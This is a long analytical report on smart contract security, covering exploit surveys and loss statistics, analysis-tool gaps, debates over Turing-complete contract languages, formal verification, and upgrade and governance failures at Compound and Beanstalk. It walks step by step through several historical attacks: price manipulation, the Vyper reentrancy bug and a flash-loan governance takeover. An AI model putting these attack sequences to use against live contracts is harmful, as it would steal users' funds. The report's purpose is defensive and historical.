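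A bridge that receives no message pays nothing, so a thief has to forge one. Someone evading a compute cap could instead hide work by withholding reports, because a processor that adds up only the reports it receives would count the missing work as zero. Nomad's contract had a similar flaw because it treated an empty entry as proof. A safer rule would let each chip do a limited amount of work and then require fresh reports from the others before it continued.

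Under that rule, a network failure would stop honest work too, so operators would want a fallback. LayerZero's verifier had one that let it continue with the two remaining servers when the outside server stopped responding, and the attackers controlled both.

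## Incident surveys: how often contract code fails and what it costs

Researchers have searched thousands of contracts for traces of attack and classified hundreds of reported thefts, because famous thefts alone don't show how often contracts fail. Attackers have exploited only a small share of the contracts that automatic tools flag as vulnerable. Faulty code or design causes most incidents, but about half of the money lost since 2022 was lost to stolen keys, deceived staff and similar causes.

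### Flagged contracts and exploited contracts

Several research groups have built tools that search contracts for known kinds of bug. Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, collected the results of six such projects, which had together examined 821,219 Ethereum contracts and flagged 23,327. The flagged contracts held about 3.1 million ether, worth roughly $600 million at the price used in the paper. Perez and Livshits replayed 20 million past transactions involving these contracts to look for signs of an attack, such as reentrant callbacks like those in the attack on The DAO.

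Such signs appeared in 463 contracts, or 1.98%. At most 8,487 ether was taken, 0.27% of the total, and 5,885 of that came from Maker testing the reentrancy attack on its own code. That leaves at most about 2,600 ether that could have been stolen.

One reason for the low figure is that most of the flagged contracts held no ether. Only about 2,000 held any, and ten of those held 95% of the total. Perez and Livshits examined five of the six richest by hand and found nothing that an outsider could exploit. Several were multisig wallets in which the attacker would have had to be one of the owners. The tools' results also conflicted. Of the 774 contracts that Oyente and Securify had both analyzed and at least one had flagged for reentrancy, only 185 were flagged by both.

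Later researchers confirmed that many of the warnings are false alarms. *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited* classifies 75% of 4,364 flagged contracts as unexploitable. If the same share applied to the earlier sample, attackers would have exploited about 8% of the exploitable contracts. Even for a standard collection of 143 "vulnerable" contracts that researchers use to test their tools, *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reports working exploits for only 91. In 30 of the others, only the owner could reach the flaw, or using it did no harm.

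Perez and Livshits found 48 identical contracts from which anyone could have withdrawn the money with a single transaction. The contracts' highest balances added up to 4,867 ether, but they usually passed the money on within a minute of receiving it, and nobody was quick enough to take it.

The sample did not include the most expensive failures, The DAO and the Parity wallets, which limits what the 0.27% can show. The DAO, which the tools never examined, lost more ether to its attacker than all 23,327 flagged contracts held. The Parity freeze locked up about 60 times as much as attackers may have taken from the whole sample, and none of the tools had flagged the Parity wallets.

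### What attackers exploit and what tools detect

Most of the later surveys concern decentralised finance (DeFi), lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) classified 181 DeFi incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022, in which victims lost at least $3.24 billion. Coding flaws contributed to 42% of the incidents, flaws in the financial design to 40%, and failures in supporting services, such as stolen keys, to 30%. Some incidents had more than one cause. Of the 87 victims that could pause their contracts, 51 did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

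Price manipulation, one of the most common design flaws, appeared in 15% of the incidents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, explain it with a simplified version of a real theft from a lending contract. The contract took its ether price from an exchange pool that held 100 ether and 400,000 dollar tokens, which implied $4,000 per ether. The pool sets its prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Bob has deposited 100 ether with the lender and borrowed $100,000. If a borrower's debt exceeds 80% of the deposit's value, anyone may repay the debt and take the deposit. The attacker does the following within one transaction:

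1. The attacker sells 100 ether to the pool. It now holds 200 ether, so it keeps 200,000 dollar tokens and pays out the other 200,000.
2. The implied price is now $1,000, so Bob's deposit appears to be worth only $100,000 and his debt is over the limit.
3. The attacker repays Bob's $100,000 and takes his 100 ether, which are really worth $400,000.
4. The attacker reverses the first trade and keeps a profit of $300,000.

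Both contracts calculated correctly, but the lender mistakenly relied on a price that a customer could move. Averaging the price over a longer period would have prevented the theft.

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five automatic tools on the contracts involved in 127 attacks, which had caused $2.3 billion in losses and came from a list compiled by Zhou and colleagues. The tools had a check for the relevant kind of flaw in only 32 cases. They detected 11 attacks, all of them reentrancy, which accounted for $149.8 million, or about 6% of the losses. Four of the tools could look for integer overflows, but none of the 127 attacks had used one.

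Slither, the most successful tool, found all 11 reentrancy problems. It also reported 69 others in the contracts. The researchers did not check these individually, but thought most were false alarms or harmless because the contracts held millions of dollars, which gave attackers a strong incentive to exploit any real flaw. They estimated that tools that test a contract against hand-written invariants might have prevented 47 of the attacks, if someone had written the right invariants.

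Zhang and colleagues studied 462 serious bugs from public audit contests, where many auditors examine the same code for prize money before launch, and 54 from real attacks and bug bounties. After removing bugs outside their scope, they had 341 from contests and 44 from deployed contracts. In each group, 79.5% belonged to types that none of 37 existing tools and methods could look for. They generously assumed that each tool finds every bug of the types it covers.

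In one example, a token contract lets owners authorise other people to spend their tokens. Alice has authorised Bob to spend 10. Eve, a stranger, asks the contract to transfer zero tokens from Alice to Bob. The contract should then update Eve's allowance, which is zero, but the programmer used the wrong name in one line, so the contract copies Bob's allowance to Eve. Eve can now spend 10 of Alice's tokens. To detect the mistake, a tool would need a description of what an allowance is for. An ethical hacker found the bug after several rounds of auditing and earned a $560,000 reward.

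People miss such bugs too. More than half of the contest bugs were found by only one auditor, which suggests that auditors missed many others. The lending service Compound lost over $80 million because of an error in an interest calculation that nine audits and a formal verification had missed.

These results may make the tools look worse than they are, because bugs that programmers find with a tool and fix before launch never appear in a list of attacks. But more recent tests still show large gaps. Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, ran six tools on 653 real contracts, 275 of them safe. On reentrancy, Slither missed only 1.1% of the vulnerable contracts but wrongly flagged 17.8% of the safe ones. All six tools did badly at detecting when an outsider can destroy a contract, the kind of flaw that froze the Parity wallets. In a survey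 of 150 developers and auditors, 70% named false alarms as a barrier to trusting the tools. The test excluded tools based on language models, and AI agents now find many bugs that these older tools cannot.

### Losses by year and by cause

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) classifies 218 incidents between January 2022 and 27 March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion. Stolen keys accounted for 24.4% of the losses and deception, such as phishing, for 19.5%. Beyer groups these with compromised suppliers and manipulated votes as "human-vector" attacks, which make up 49.6% of the losses but only 32% of the incidents. Among code and design flaws, faulty access control cost the most, at 12.8% of the losses, followed by price manipulation at 8.6%. Reentrancy accounted for 3.3%.

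| Year | Incidents | Losses | Human-vector share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | $2.91 billion | 17.3% |
| 2023 | 53 | $1.28 billion | 65.6% |
| 2024 | 45 | $1.08 billion | 74.6% |
| 2025 | 59 | $2.36 billion | 70.8% |
| 2026, to 27 March | 15 | $0.13 billion | 25.3% |

These shares depend heavily on a few large cases. The eight largest incidents account for half of the money lost. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from Ronin as a case of stolen keys, but the human-vector total for 2022 is only $502 million, so it cannot include Ronin. Adding it would raise the human-vector share to about 39% for 2022 and about 58% for the whole period. In 2025, a single theft from the exchange Bybit produced most of the human-vector losses, and without it that year's share falls from 71% to about 25%. Beyer also works for an audit company, which has an interest in showing that most losses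 fall outside the scope of an audit. The incident counts are less sensitive to large cases, and code and design flaws caused more than 60% of incidents in every year.

Estimates of the annual total differ even more. For 2024, Beyer counts $1.08 billion. Abdelaziz and colleagues cite $2.2 billion from the analysis company Chainalysis, while The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) gives Chainalysis's 2024 total as $3.38 billion. The two Chainalysis figures presumably cover different kinds of theft or reflect later revisions. Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion for 2025 up to early December. Its data include thefts from individuals. Fortune (2025) reported 158,000 of these, most of which would never appear in a list of contract exploits.

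The latest counts show more thefts but smaller total losses than in early 2025. The security company Blockaid recorded 212 exploits in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and losses of about $1.1 billion. Unchained (2026) reported that 74% of the money was lost through stolen credentials, compromised signers and other failures of operational security, although faulty contracts caused more of the incidents. Beyer's low share for early 2026 is consistent with this, since that dataset ends three weeks before the theft from KelpDAO. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) puts losses for the same six months below $1 billion. It attributes the lower total to the absence of another record theft and warns against taking it as a sign of safety.

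Two large cases followed in September. White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* describes the theft from Bitget and an unauthorised withdrawal of 3,998.5 bitcoin, about $320 million, from Liquid Network. The people who made the Liquid withdrawal claimed to be ethical hackers and returned 3,400 of the coins. A survey could record the Liquid loss as about $320 million, or as about $48 million if it subtracts the returned coins.

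### The Bybit theft of February 2025

Bybit lost about $1.4 billion in February 2025 in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Fortune reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. The money was in a "cold" wallet, whose keys the owner keeps away from everyday internet use, and moving it required signatures from several people.

According to Beyer, the attackers used targeted phishing to get the signers to approve a disguised upgrade of the wallet's contract, which handed over control of the wallet. The contract received the required signatures and carried out the signed message. Auditors had examined the contract but not the interface the signers used to approve transactions.

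The approval interface was part of the trusted computing base. The rule was that no money leaves without the owners' informed consent, and the signers relied on the interface to learn what they were signing. The contract could check that the signatures were valid, but not what the signers believed they were approving.

Attackers have continued to target signers. Blockaid told The Block that in two of the four largest thefts in the first half of 2026, attackers approached signers on LinkedIn and then compromised a multisig. Blockaid saw "no structural reason" for this to stop.

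### Audits and the missing denominator

In Beyer's data, 48% of the incidents hit projects that had already had at least one public audit. Whether that reflects badly on audits depends on how many projects had been audited, which researchers have rarely tried to measure. Zhou and colleagues did so by taking 776 DeFi projects from a public list and checking which had suffered an attack by April 2022. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). Audited projects made up 41% of the victims, but their attack rate was about a quarter of the rate for unaudited projects.

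Audits may not explain the difference, since teams that pay for them are probably more careful in other ways. The audit records also date from June 2022, so a team that hired auditors only after a theft would count as audited. In a separate analysis of the incidents alone, Zhou and colleagues found no strong evidence that audits and pause functions reduced the damage.

Overall, 56 of the 776 projects, or 7.2%, had suffered at least one attack. The annual rate depends on how long the projects had been running. It is about 7% if they had run for one year on average, and about 2.4% if they had run for three. The main public source of DeFi data doesn't supply launch dates. *ASRI* (2026), a proposed risk index for cryptocurrency markets, leaves out the age and exploit history of contracts for lack of reliable data. The 7.2% figure may also be too low, because projects that collapsed after an attack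 may have disappeared from the list.

Value at risk is just as important. Zhou and colleagues found that bridges had lost $860 million and exchanges $450 million. In August 2022 bridges held $11.4 billion and exchanges $27.7 billion, so losses equaled about 7.5% of holdings for bridges and 1.6% for exchanges. These percentages allow only a rough comparison because they divide four years of losses by the value held on one day, after a steep fall in the market.

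A few companies now publish annual exploit probabilities for individual projects. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites an estimate from the ratings company Credora that the lending service Morpho has a 0.13% chance of a contract exploit each year. Such a low estimate is hard to test against experience, because even 100 projects with that risk would together have only about one exploit every eight years on average.

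### The chance that a given program fails

A contract that nobody has exploited may be free of usable flaws, or it may hold too little money to attract an attacker. It may also have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Balancer's rounding error was public for more than four years, and Truebit's contract survived for about five. The chance of an exploit over some period is the product of three others:

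chance of exploit = F × D × U,

where F is the chance that the program has a usable flaw, D is the chance that someone hostile finds it if it exists, and U is the chance that the finder uses it. Suppose that 20% of programs have a usable flaw, attackers find one in ten of the flaws and they use every one they find. Then 2% of the programs suffer an exploit, close to the rate in Perez and Livshits's sample. If the same programs guarded something far more valuable, attackers might search harder and find nine flaws in ten, and the rate would rise to 18% without any change in the code.

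The surveys measure only the product. They show which kinds of flaw attackers have used and give a minimum count of the programs that had one. They cannot supply F for a particular program, and a rate taken from thousands of nearly empty contracts would be far too low for a program that a well-funded attacker wants to break. D can also change over time. If AI agents make it cheaper to search for flaws, old programs become more likely to fail even if their code has not changed.

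The surveys of attacks also count a failure only when somebody loses money. They would not have counted devops199's takeover of Parity's library if devops199 had not then destroyed it.

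## Theory and comparison: is expressive code the cause?

A ban on unbounded loops would not have prevented any of the four best-documented failures, although the generality of Ethereum's contract language does limit what automatic checkers can do. Critics often blame Ethereum's thefts on that generality, and a loop ban is the remedy they most often propose. HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non Turing Complete* argues that the recursive call that emptied The DAO was possible only because Solidity is Turing-complete, and that a language without recursion or complex loops would be easier to test for flaws.

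### What no checker can do

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had written such a checker. Anyone could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

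Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. One such question is whether a contract can ever pay a stranger. A contract could run some other program and then pay its own caller. It would pay only if the other program stopped, so a checker that always answered the payment question correctly would also solve the halting problem.

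Every transaction on Ethereum eventually stops because its gas is limited. Continuations' *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs* points out that this doesn't settle the questions users care about, such as whether a new contract will make an existing one misbehave. With a gas limit, a checker could in principle run a contract on every possible input. But an input of just two 256-bit numbers has about 10^154 possible values, and removing loops from the language doesn't reduce that number.

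The theorems rule out a checker that handles every program, always answers and never makes a mistake. A tool can still be useful even if it sometimes raises false alarms, as the tools in the surveys do. People can also prove properties of a particular program. In Ethereum's cupcake contract, the refill function first checks who is calling, so it is easy to prove that only the owner can refill the machine. *Dissecting Smart Contract Languages* (2023), a survey that classes 54% of contract languages as Turing-complete, therefore goes too far in claiming that people can validate contracts in such languages only by reviewing the code.

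Dropping loops can make the cost of running a program predictable. Clarity, the language of the Stacks blockchain, is deliberately not Turing-complete. According to Stacks, a tool can work out the cost of any call in advance, so no call runs out of gas halfway through.

The benefit is smaller for rules that must hold over a contract's whole life. A contract with memory can carry out one step of a long calculation each time somebody calls it, and people can keep calling it. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) proved that a blockchain can perform any computation by spreading it over many transactions, even if its language has no unbounded loops. An invariant such as "payouts never exceed deposits" must hold for every sequence of calls, however simple each call is.

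Programs without loops can also take a very long time to run. Suppose one contract calls a second contract twice, the second calls a third twice, and so on for 50 steps. None contains a loop, but the last contract runs 2^50 times, or about a million billion. In *Computation And Turing-Completeness*, a chapter of Ethereum's whitepaper, Buterin concluded that leaving out loops is "far from a neat solution".

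### How many contracts use loops

Buterin also wrote that only one of the contracts he and his colleagues had thought of needed a loop, and that 26 copies of a single line could replace the loop. Later counts of real contracts partly support him. HackerNoon reports that computer scientists at the University of Applied Sciences Ruhr West in Germany analyzed 53,575 contracts. They found for-loops, which usually repeat a step once for each item in a list, in 24.8% and recursion in 3.6%. Another 6.9% used a construct that normally requires a Turing-complete language.

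Mariano, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Loops in Smart Contracts*, found loops in about one in five of 22,685 contracts. But the share rises steeply with size. About four in five contracts of 500 to 1,000 lines had at least one loop, as did almost all longer ones. The average over all contracts is therefore a poor guide to the large programs that run exchanges and lending services.

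Most of the loops were simple. The typical loop contained two lines, 88% worked through a list or table, and fewer than 5% contained another loop. Only 18% repeated a fixed number of times, and a variable number causes trouble for tools that check a loop by writing out every repetition. Mariano and colleagues designed a small language with a few standard operations, such as "add up this list" or "change every entry that meets this condition". It could describe at least 56% of the 1,220 loops they tested, and 81% of those descriptions matched the original loop exactly. This suggests that many programmers could do without general loops if their language offered the right replacements.

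HackerNoon cites the German figures as evidence that Ethereum doesn't need a Turing-complete language. But the same figures make it less likely that Turing-completeness causes most of the thefts. If few contracts use open-ended loops, removing those loops would leave most contracts, and most of their bugs, unchanged.

Many useful rules need memory. Ethereum Foundation's *Stateful Turing Complete Policies* (2015) makes this point with a withdrawal limit, a kind of rule that Bitcoin's scripts can't express. Neither a withdrawal limit nor a cap on training compute requires an unbounded loop.

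### What did the damage in four cases

The DAO theft is the best example for the critics, because the attacker used a form of recursion. But the repeated calls came through payments, and neither the attacker's code nor the fund's needed a loop, so banning loops alone would not have stopped the attack. The restricted design that Buterin discussed in the whitepaper also allowed only one copy of each contract in a chain of unfinished calls. That rule would have blocked the theft, because the fund's first call was still unfinished when the second arrived.

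Loops played no part in the flaws at Parity and Nomad. BeautyChain's batch transfer looped through a list of recipients, but the mistake was in the multiplication before any tokens moved. A programmer could have made all these mistakes in a language without unbounded loops.

| Case | What did the damage | A narrower restriction that would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | A payment that ran the recipient's code before the fund updated its records | One unfinished call per contract |
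| Parity theft, July 2017 | A public set-up function, exposed by a rule that forwarded unknown calls | Forwarding only for listed functions |
| Parity freeze, November 2017 | A shared library that anyone could own and destroy | Libraries without changeable storage |
| BeautyChain, 2018 | A multiplication that wrapped round to zero | Checked arithmetic |
| Nomad, 2022 | A missing entry that counted as an approved one | An error when an entry is missing |

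The claim holds up better if "expressive" covers all these freedoms as well as loops. Each restriction in the table removes something a contract could otherwise do, and several barely limit honest programmers. Few people, for example, want a payment total to wrap round to zero. The ban on repeated calls is more limiting, because some useful contracts rely on callbacks. The table was also compiled in hindsight, and the next attacker may use a freedom that isn't in it.

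### Bitcoin's disabled operations

Bitcoin's scripting language never had loops, but it once had more operations. A developer recalled in the mailing-list thread *Script Abuse Potential?* (2017) that Satoshi disabled OP_CAT, which joins two pieces of data, on 15 August 2010, the day of the overflow attack on Bitcoin. The blog post *wtf is op cat* lists 15 operations that Satoshi disabled in the same change, including multiplication, division and shifts. Satoshi labelled the change "misc changes" and apparently left no explanation.

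According to *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (GSR)* (Julian, 2025), the main worry was that scripts could exhaust the computers that ran them. A script that copies one byte, joins the copy to the original and repeats this 40 times produces about a terabyte of data without a loop. But Bitcoin's software already rejected anything longer than 5,000 bytes, so the blog post describes the removal as a blanket precaution.

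Some developers now want to restore the operations. *BIP 441* (Russell and Moik, 2026), a draft proposal from March, would do so for a new type of script. Its companion draft, *BIP 440*, would address the worry about computation by giving each script a budget for it, much as gas does on Ethereum.

Bitcoin's history cannot show how much safer its simpler language made it. Nobody could have built The DAO in Bitcoin scripts, which can't keep records, so Bitcoin had no such fund to rob. But people still wanted such services, and many bitcoin owners now use wrapped bitcoins on more expressive blockchains, where thieves can steal them, as happened at Nomad.

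### Vyper and the Curve thefts

Vyper, a second language for Ethereum contracts, is designed to be simple, secure and easy to audit. HackerNoon described it as not Turing-complete and recommended it to programmers who wanted more security. Vyper has had a built-in lock against reentrancy since one of its earliest versions. If a programmer marks several functions with the same key, the compiler should give them one shared lock, so that nobody can enter one while another is still running. Curve, a pool-based exchange, relied on these locks.

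In July 2021, the Vyper compiler stopped sharing one lock among functions marked with the same key. The Vyper team's post-mortem traces the mistake to a long reorganisation of the compiler. One version stored locks in the same places as ordinary variables, and in one contract a lock overlapped with the management fee. A user noticed failing tests, and the team withdrew that version. While correcting the overlap, the developers removed the code that checked whether a key already had a lock, so from version 0.2.15 every marked function got its own.

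Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, simulated the attack on the compiled code of an affected pool:

1. The attacker holds all 2,000 of the pool's tokens, which are shares in its money, and asks to redeem 200.
2. The withdrawal function reads the total of 2,000 and pays out ether, which runs the attacker's code.
3. That code calls the deposit function, whose separate lock is open, and receives 106 new tokens.
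4. The withdrawal function resumes and records a new total of 1,800, based on the number it read earlier.

The attacker now owns 1,906 tokens, but the pool's recorded total is only 1,800. The pool divides by that total to calculate each share, so every token now redeems for too much.

The compiler's tests had never covered entering one locked function from another with the same key, although shared keys existed only to prevent this. The developers fixed the bug about four months after introducing it and added the missing test. They did not realise that live contracts were in danger and did not notify the projects that had used the faulty versions, whose contracts kept the broken locks.

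Attackers began exploiting them on 30 July 2023. According to OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline*, responders found two separate locks in the compiled code, realised that other pools were exposed and deleted their public messages about the flaw. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, put the thefts at about $70 million, or about $52 million after friendly hackers rescued some of the money.

The pools' source code correctly asked for a shared lock, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading that code alone. As Baek notes, the lock could even have been proved correct from the source code if the proof assumed that the compiler worked correctly. Vyper spares programmers many mistakes by having the compiler choose where to store data. But one mistake in the compiler broke the shared locks in every contract that used an affected version. The simpler language had not made the trusted computing base smaller.

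Updating the records before paying would have protected the pools even with broken locks. Reitwiessner had published that correction before The DAO theft. Baek has also proved that the lock works in a later Curve pool, compiled with a corrected version of Vyper. The proof is about the compiled code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

### The deposit contract

Anyone who wants to become an Ethereum validator has to send ether to a single contract, which has been running since October 2020. Its developers first wrote it in Vyper and then rewrote it in Solidity. The compiled program is 6,358 bytes long, and nobody can change it. According to Baek, the contract had recorded 2,565,727 deposits by 7 October 2026. At the traditional 32 ether per validator, these would total about 82 million ether. Deposits can be smaller or larger, so the true total differs, but it is worth on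 the order of $100 billion. No attacker is known to have exploited the contract.

The contract does very little, which helps. It records deposits and publishes a count and a root, the same kind of fingerprint that BNB Bridge used. It has no owner, never runs a stranger's code and has no function for paying money out, so a thief would have to trick the network into crediting a false deposit. It has loops, but they run at most 32 times, once for each level of the tree of fingerprints under the root.

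The difficult part is that the contract stores only a few dozen fingerprints, not the full list. It updates them with each deposit, and the resulting root must match the one calculated from the whole list. Researchers first proved this on paper and checked part of the proof by computer. Cassez (2021), in *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny*, then produced the first machine-checked proof of the method. Cassez noted that the computer-checked part of the earlier proof did not include a formal definition of the tree.

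Baek proved the result for the compiled code on the blockchain. If the contract starts in a correct state, its storage after any series of valid blocks represents exactly the deposits that went through, in the right order, with the right count and root. The work revealed no flaw in the contract, but an earlier version of the proof wrongly assumed that the code of certain system contracts contained no byte that could stand for a call to another contract. One of them contained such bytes as harmless data, so Baek had to replace the assumption.

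Since May 2025, Ethereum has taken new deposits from log entries that the contract writes, without checking them against the root. The old theorem about the root is still true, but it therefore matters less. Baek proved that a single valid deposit produces the right log entry. No one has yet proved that the entries match the deposits one for one over a whole history, although the network now relies on this.

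People can also verify code written in a language with no safety features. Another contract, which handles validators' requests to withdraw, consists of 504 bytes written by hand in assembly, the low-level notation for the instructions that nodes run. Baek proved that under stated conditions it never loses, duplicates or reorders a request. One expected guarantee turned out to be false, because an overflow can make the contract charge less than the official fee. But in Baek's example the sender would still have to pay more than 10^47 times all the ether in existence.

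AI agents wrote these proofs, along with those for six other contracts, in 15 days. Baek spent roughly 60 to 75 hours directing them and built on tools from earlier months. The hardest part was making sure each theorem stated the intended property. An early theorem about the exchange Uniswap, for instance, could match a withdrawal with the wrong balances. The project supports Dalrymple's expectation that AI will make proofs take much less work, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

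### Call paths that only attackers used

Developers can also restrict what a contract can do without changing its language. In *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts*, Chen, Minwalla and colleagues (2026) studied 37 hacked DeFi projects on Ethereum. For each one, they compared the sequence of the project's functions that ran in the attack with the sequences in every earlier transaction. In 32 cases, the attack's sequence had never occurred before. Four other attacks looked familiar at first but contained new sequences among the deeper calls.

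In most projects, few complicated paths of any kind had occurred before the attack. In 17 of them, the attack was the first time an outsider's contract had combined the project's functions in a complicated way. If the projects had allowed only their developers to introduce such combinations, those 17 attacks would have failed and no earlier user would have noticed the restriction.

Chen and colleagues built CrossGuard, a tool that applies a more flexible version of this rule. It adds code to a project's contracts so that they report to a guard contract when a function starts and ends. Simple, independent calls go through. The guard rejects a transaction if a call re-enters the project before an earlier call has finished, or depends on data that an earlier call in the same transaction changed. Administrators can approve exceptions.

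In a replay of past transactions, CrossGuard blocked 35 of the 37 attacks and rejected an average of 0.26% of legitimate transactions. It added about 3.5% to gas costs. An attacker who knew the rules might try to split an attack into several innocent-looking transactions, but Chen and colleagues judged that this would not have worked for 31 of the 35. Some of those attacks needed the complicated path. Others used single-transaction loans, as the Cetus attacker did, so splitting the attacks would have forced the attackers to risk their own money.

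The sample favours CrossGuard, because Chen and colleagues left out bridges and any attack that needed only a single simple call, such as an overflow or a call to a set-up function that anyone could use. Of the four cases in the table, only The DAO is the kind of attack CrossGuard is designed to stop. The others followed paths through the code that an honest user might also take, but with inputs or callers that the contract should have rejected.

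The restriction also wrongly blocks a larger share of transactions on busy platforms. On the lending service Aave and on Lido, which lets people pool ether for validators, CrossGuard wrongly rejected more than 7% of recent transactions. Other developers constantly build new services on these platforms, so unfamiliar paths are part of normal use. If administrators approved each new path within an hour, the average rate of wrong rejections for Aave, Lido and Uniswap would fall from about 5% to about 0.2%. Users would then depend on those administrators to tell new services from attacks.

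## Live systems: what happens when contract code is changed or cannot be

Developers who can change a live contract can repair it, but they can also introduce mistakes, and attackers can gain the same power to change it. Contracts that nobody can change avoid both problems, but they can become unsafe years later if something they depend on changes. The cases do not show that either kind is safer overall, but they do suggest that a contract should be quick to stop and slow to rewrite.

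### How an upgradeable contract works

Most upgradeable contracts use delegatecall, the command that connected Parity's wallets to their shared library. Users deal with a small contract called a proxy, which holds the money and records. The proxy runs the code of a second contract, the implementation, using the proxy's storage. Unlike Parity's wallets, an upgradeable proxy keeps the implementation's address in its storage, so anyone with the right permission can replace that address.

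If the owner of Ethereum's cupcake machine had built it this way, they could add the missing withdrawal function by publishing a second implementation that included it and pointing the proxy to it. Customers would keep using the same address, and their balances would stay in the proxy. The owner could just as easily publish an implementation that set every balance to zero.

The new code also has to keep each variable where the old code stored it. Compiled contracts refer to storage by numbered slots, not by name, and *FlexiContracts* (Hossain, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) shows how adding or reordering variables shifts the later ones to different slots. Suppose the first version keeps the stock of cupcakes in slot 1 and the price in slot 2. If a programmer inserts a new variable at the front, the second version reads the stock from slot 2, which holds the old price. It reads the price from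 slot 3, which is empty, so it charges nothing for the cupcakes.

More rarely, developers destroy a contract and put a new one with different code at the same address. Parity couldn't have rescued its library this way in 2017, because Ethereum did not yet have the command that makes this practical.

### How many contracts can change, and who can change them

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) put upgradeable contracts at 3% of 44 million contracts. Most upgradeable contracts seem never to change. In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts in the histories of Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, of which 83,085, or about 10%, had switched to new code. Their total excludes contracts that had only ever used delegatecall on a single target, so the share among all upgradeable contracts must be lower. *Demystifying the Characteristics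 for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 Ethereum proxies, or 1.81%, had ever changed their implementation.

Depositors have to trust whoever holds the power to upgrade a contract, even if that person never uses it. Researchers know little about who these people are. A 2022 count, summarised in *UPC Sentinel* (2025), found that single private keys and multisigs controlled a significant share of upgradeable contracts. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) calls it bad practice for one key to control an application with thousands of users, but leaves the question of who governs upgrades to future research. The holder can also change. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) identified 185 proxies whose upgrades came from different owners.

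Users often can't find out for themselves whether a contract is upgradeable or what code it runs. Wang and colleagues checked the upgraded contracts in their study on Etherscan and BscScan, two websites that people use to inspect contracts. The sites failed to identify 64,273 of them, more than three quarters, as upgradeable, and displayed the wrong code for another 319.

Large projects often leave upgrades to a vote of token holders, who can lend their votes to delegates. Power is still often concentrated in a few delegates. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied 54 organisations run by such votes. In the median organisation, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest controlled about 98%. In about two thirds of the 38 organisations where the comparison was possible, the largest delegate had enough votes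 to meet the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid decision. That delegate could decide a vote alone if no one else turned up. Other delegates may still outvote the largest one, and Madhwal and colleagues stress that their figures are not evidence of capture.

### A faulty update at Compound

Compound, a lending service, rewards lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. In September 2021 they approved Proposal 62, which a community member had written to let Compound set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. The change took effect at the end of the month.

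For each market, the contract kept a running total of the rewards earned per unit deposited. For each user, it also recorded what that total had been when the user last received a reward. The next reward was the deposit multiplied by the difference between the two numbers. All the running totals began at the same large number, not at zero. If a user had no recorded total, the code should have used that starting number. The new code did so only when the market's total was greater than the starting number, but the condition should have been "greater than or equal to".

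In markets that had not paid any rewards, the total still equaled the starting number. Suppose that number is 1,000 and a user with no marker has deposited 5 units. The correct reward is 5 × (1,000 − 1,000), or 0 tokens. The contract read the missing marker as zero and credited 5 × (1,000 − 0), or 5,000 tokens. Nomad's bridge later failed in a similar way, because its code also treated a missing entry as a real value.

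About 280,000 COMP, worth more than $80 million, was at risk. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, told users that nobody could switch off the rewards and that any change to the code would take seven days. The seven days covered a review period, a vote and two days in a timelock. Compound had a guardian who could pause borrowing and some other functions, but not the rewards.

On 3 October, while the repair was still going through the process, someone made the problem worse by calling a separate reservoir, which moved roughly 202,000 more tokens into the faulty contract. The reservoir made half a COMP available for every new block but transferred the tokens only when somebody called it, and nobody had done so for about two months. Some recipients returned their tokens voluntarily. The corrected code took effect more than a week after the faulty update.

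Proposal 62 had gone through the same process, so reviewers had a week to find the wrong comparison and missed it. The delay then held up a tiny correction that hardly anyone opposed. A faster route for urgent repairs would have saved a lot of money at Compound, but a thief could use the same route by describing a malicious change as an urgent repair.

### Capturing the update process

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay at one dollar, had a fast route of this kind. Its depositors voted on changes, and an emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to put a proposal into effect one day after its submission. In April 2022 an attacker used the rule to empty the project:

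1. On 16 April the attacker submitted a proposal whose code would send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in single-transaction loans.
3. The attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk and immediately held more than two thirds of the votes.
4. The attacker approved and executed the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loans.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept nearly $80 million, and much of the rest was value lost when Beanstalk's own tokens collapsed. All the code ran as written, including the rule that gave a depositor immediate full voting rights.

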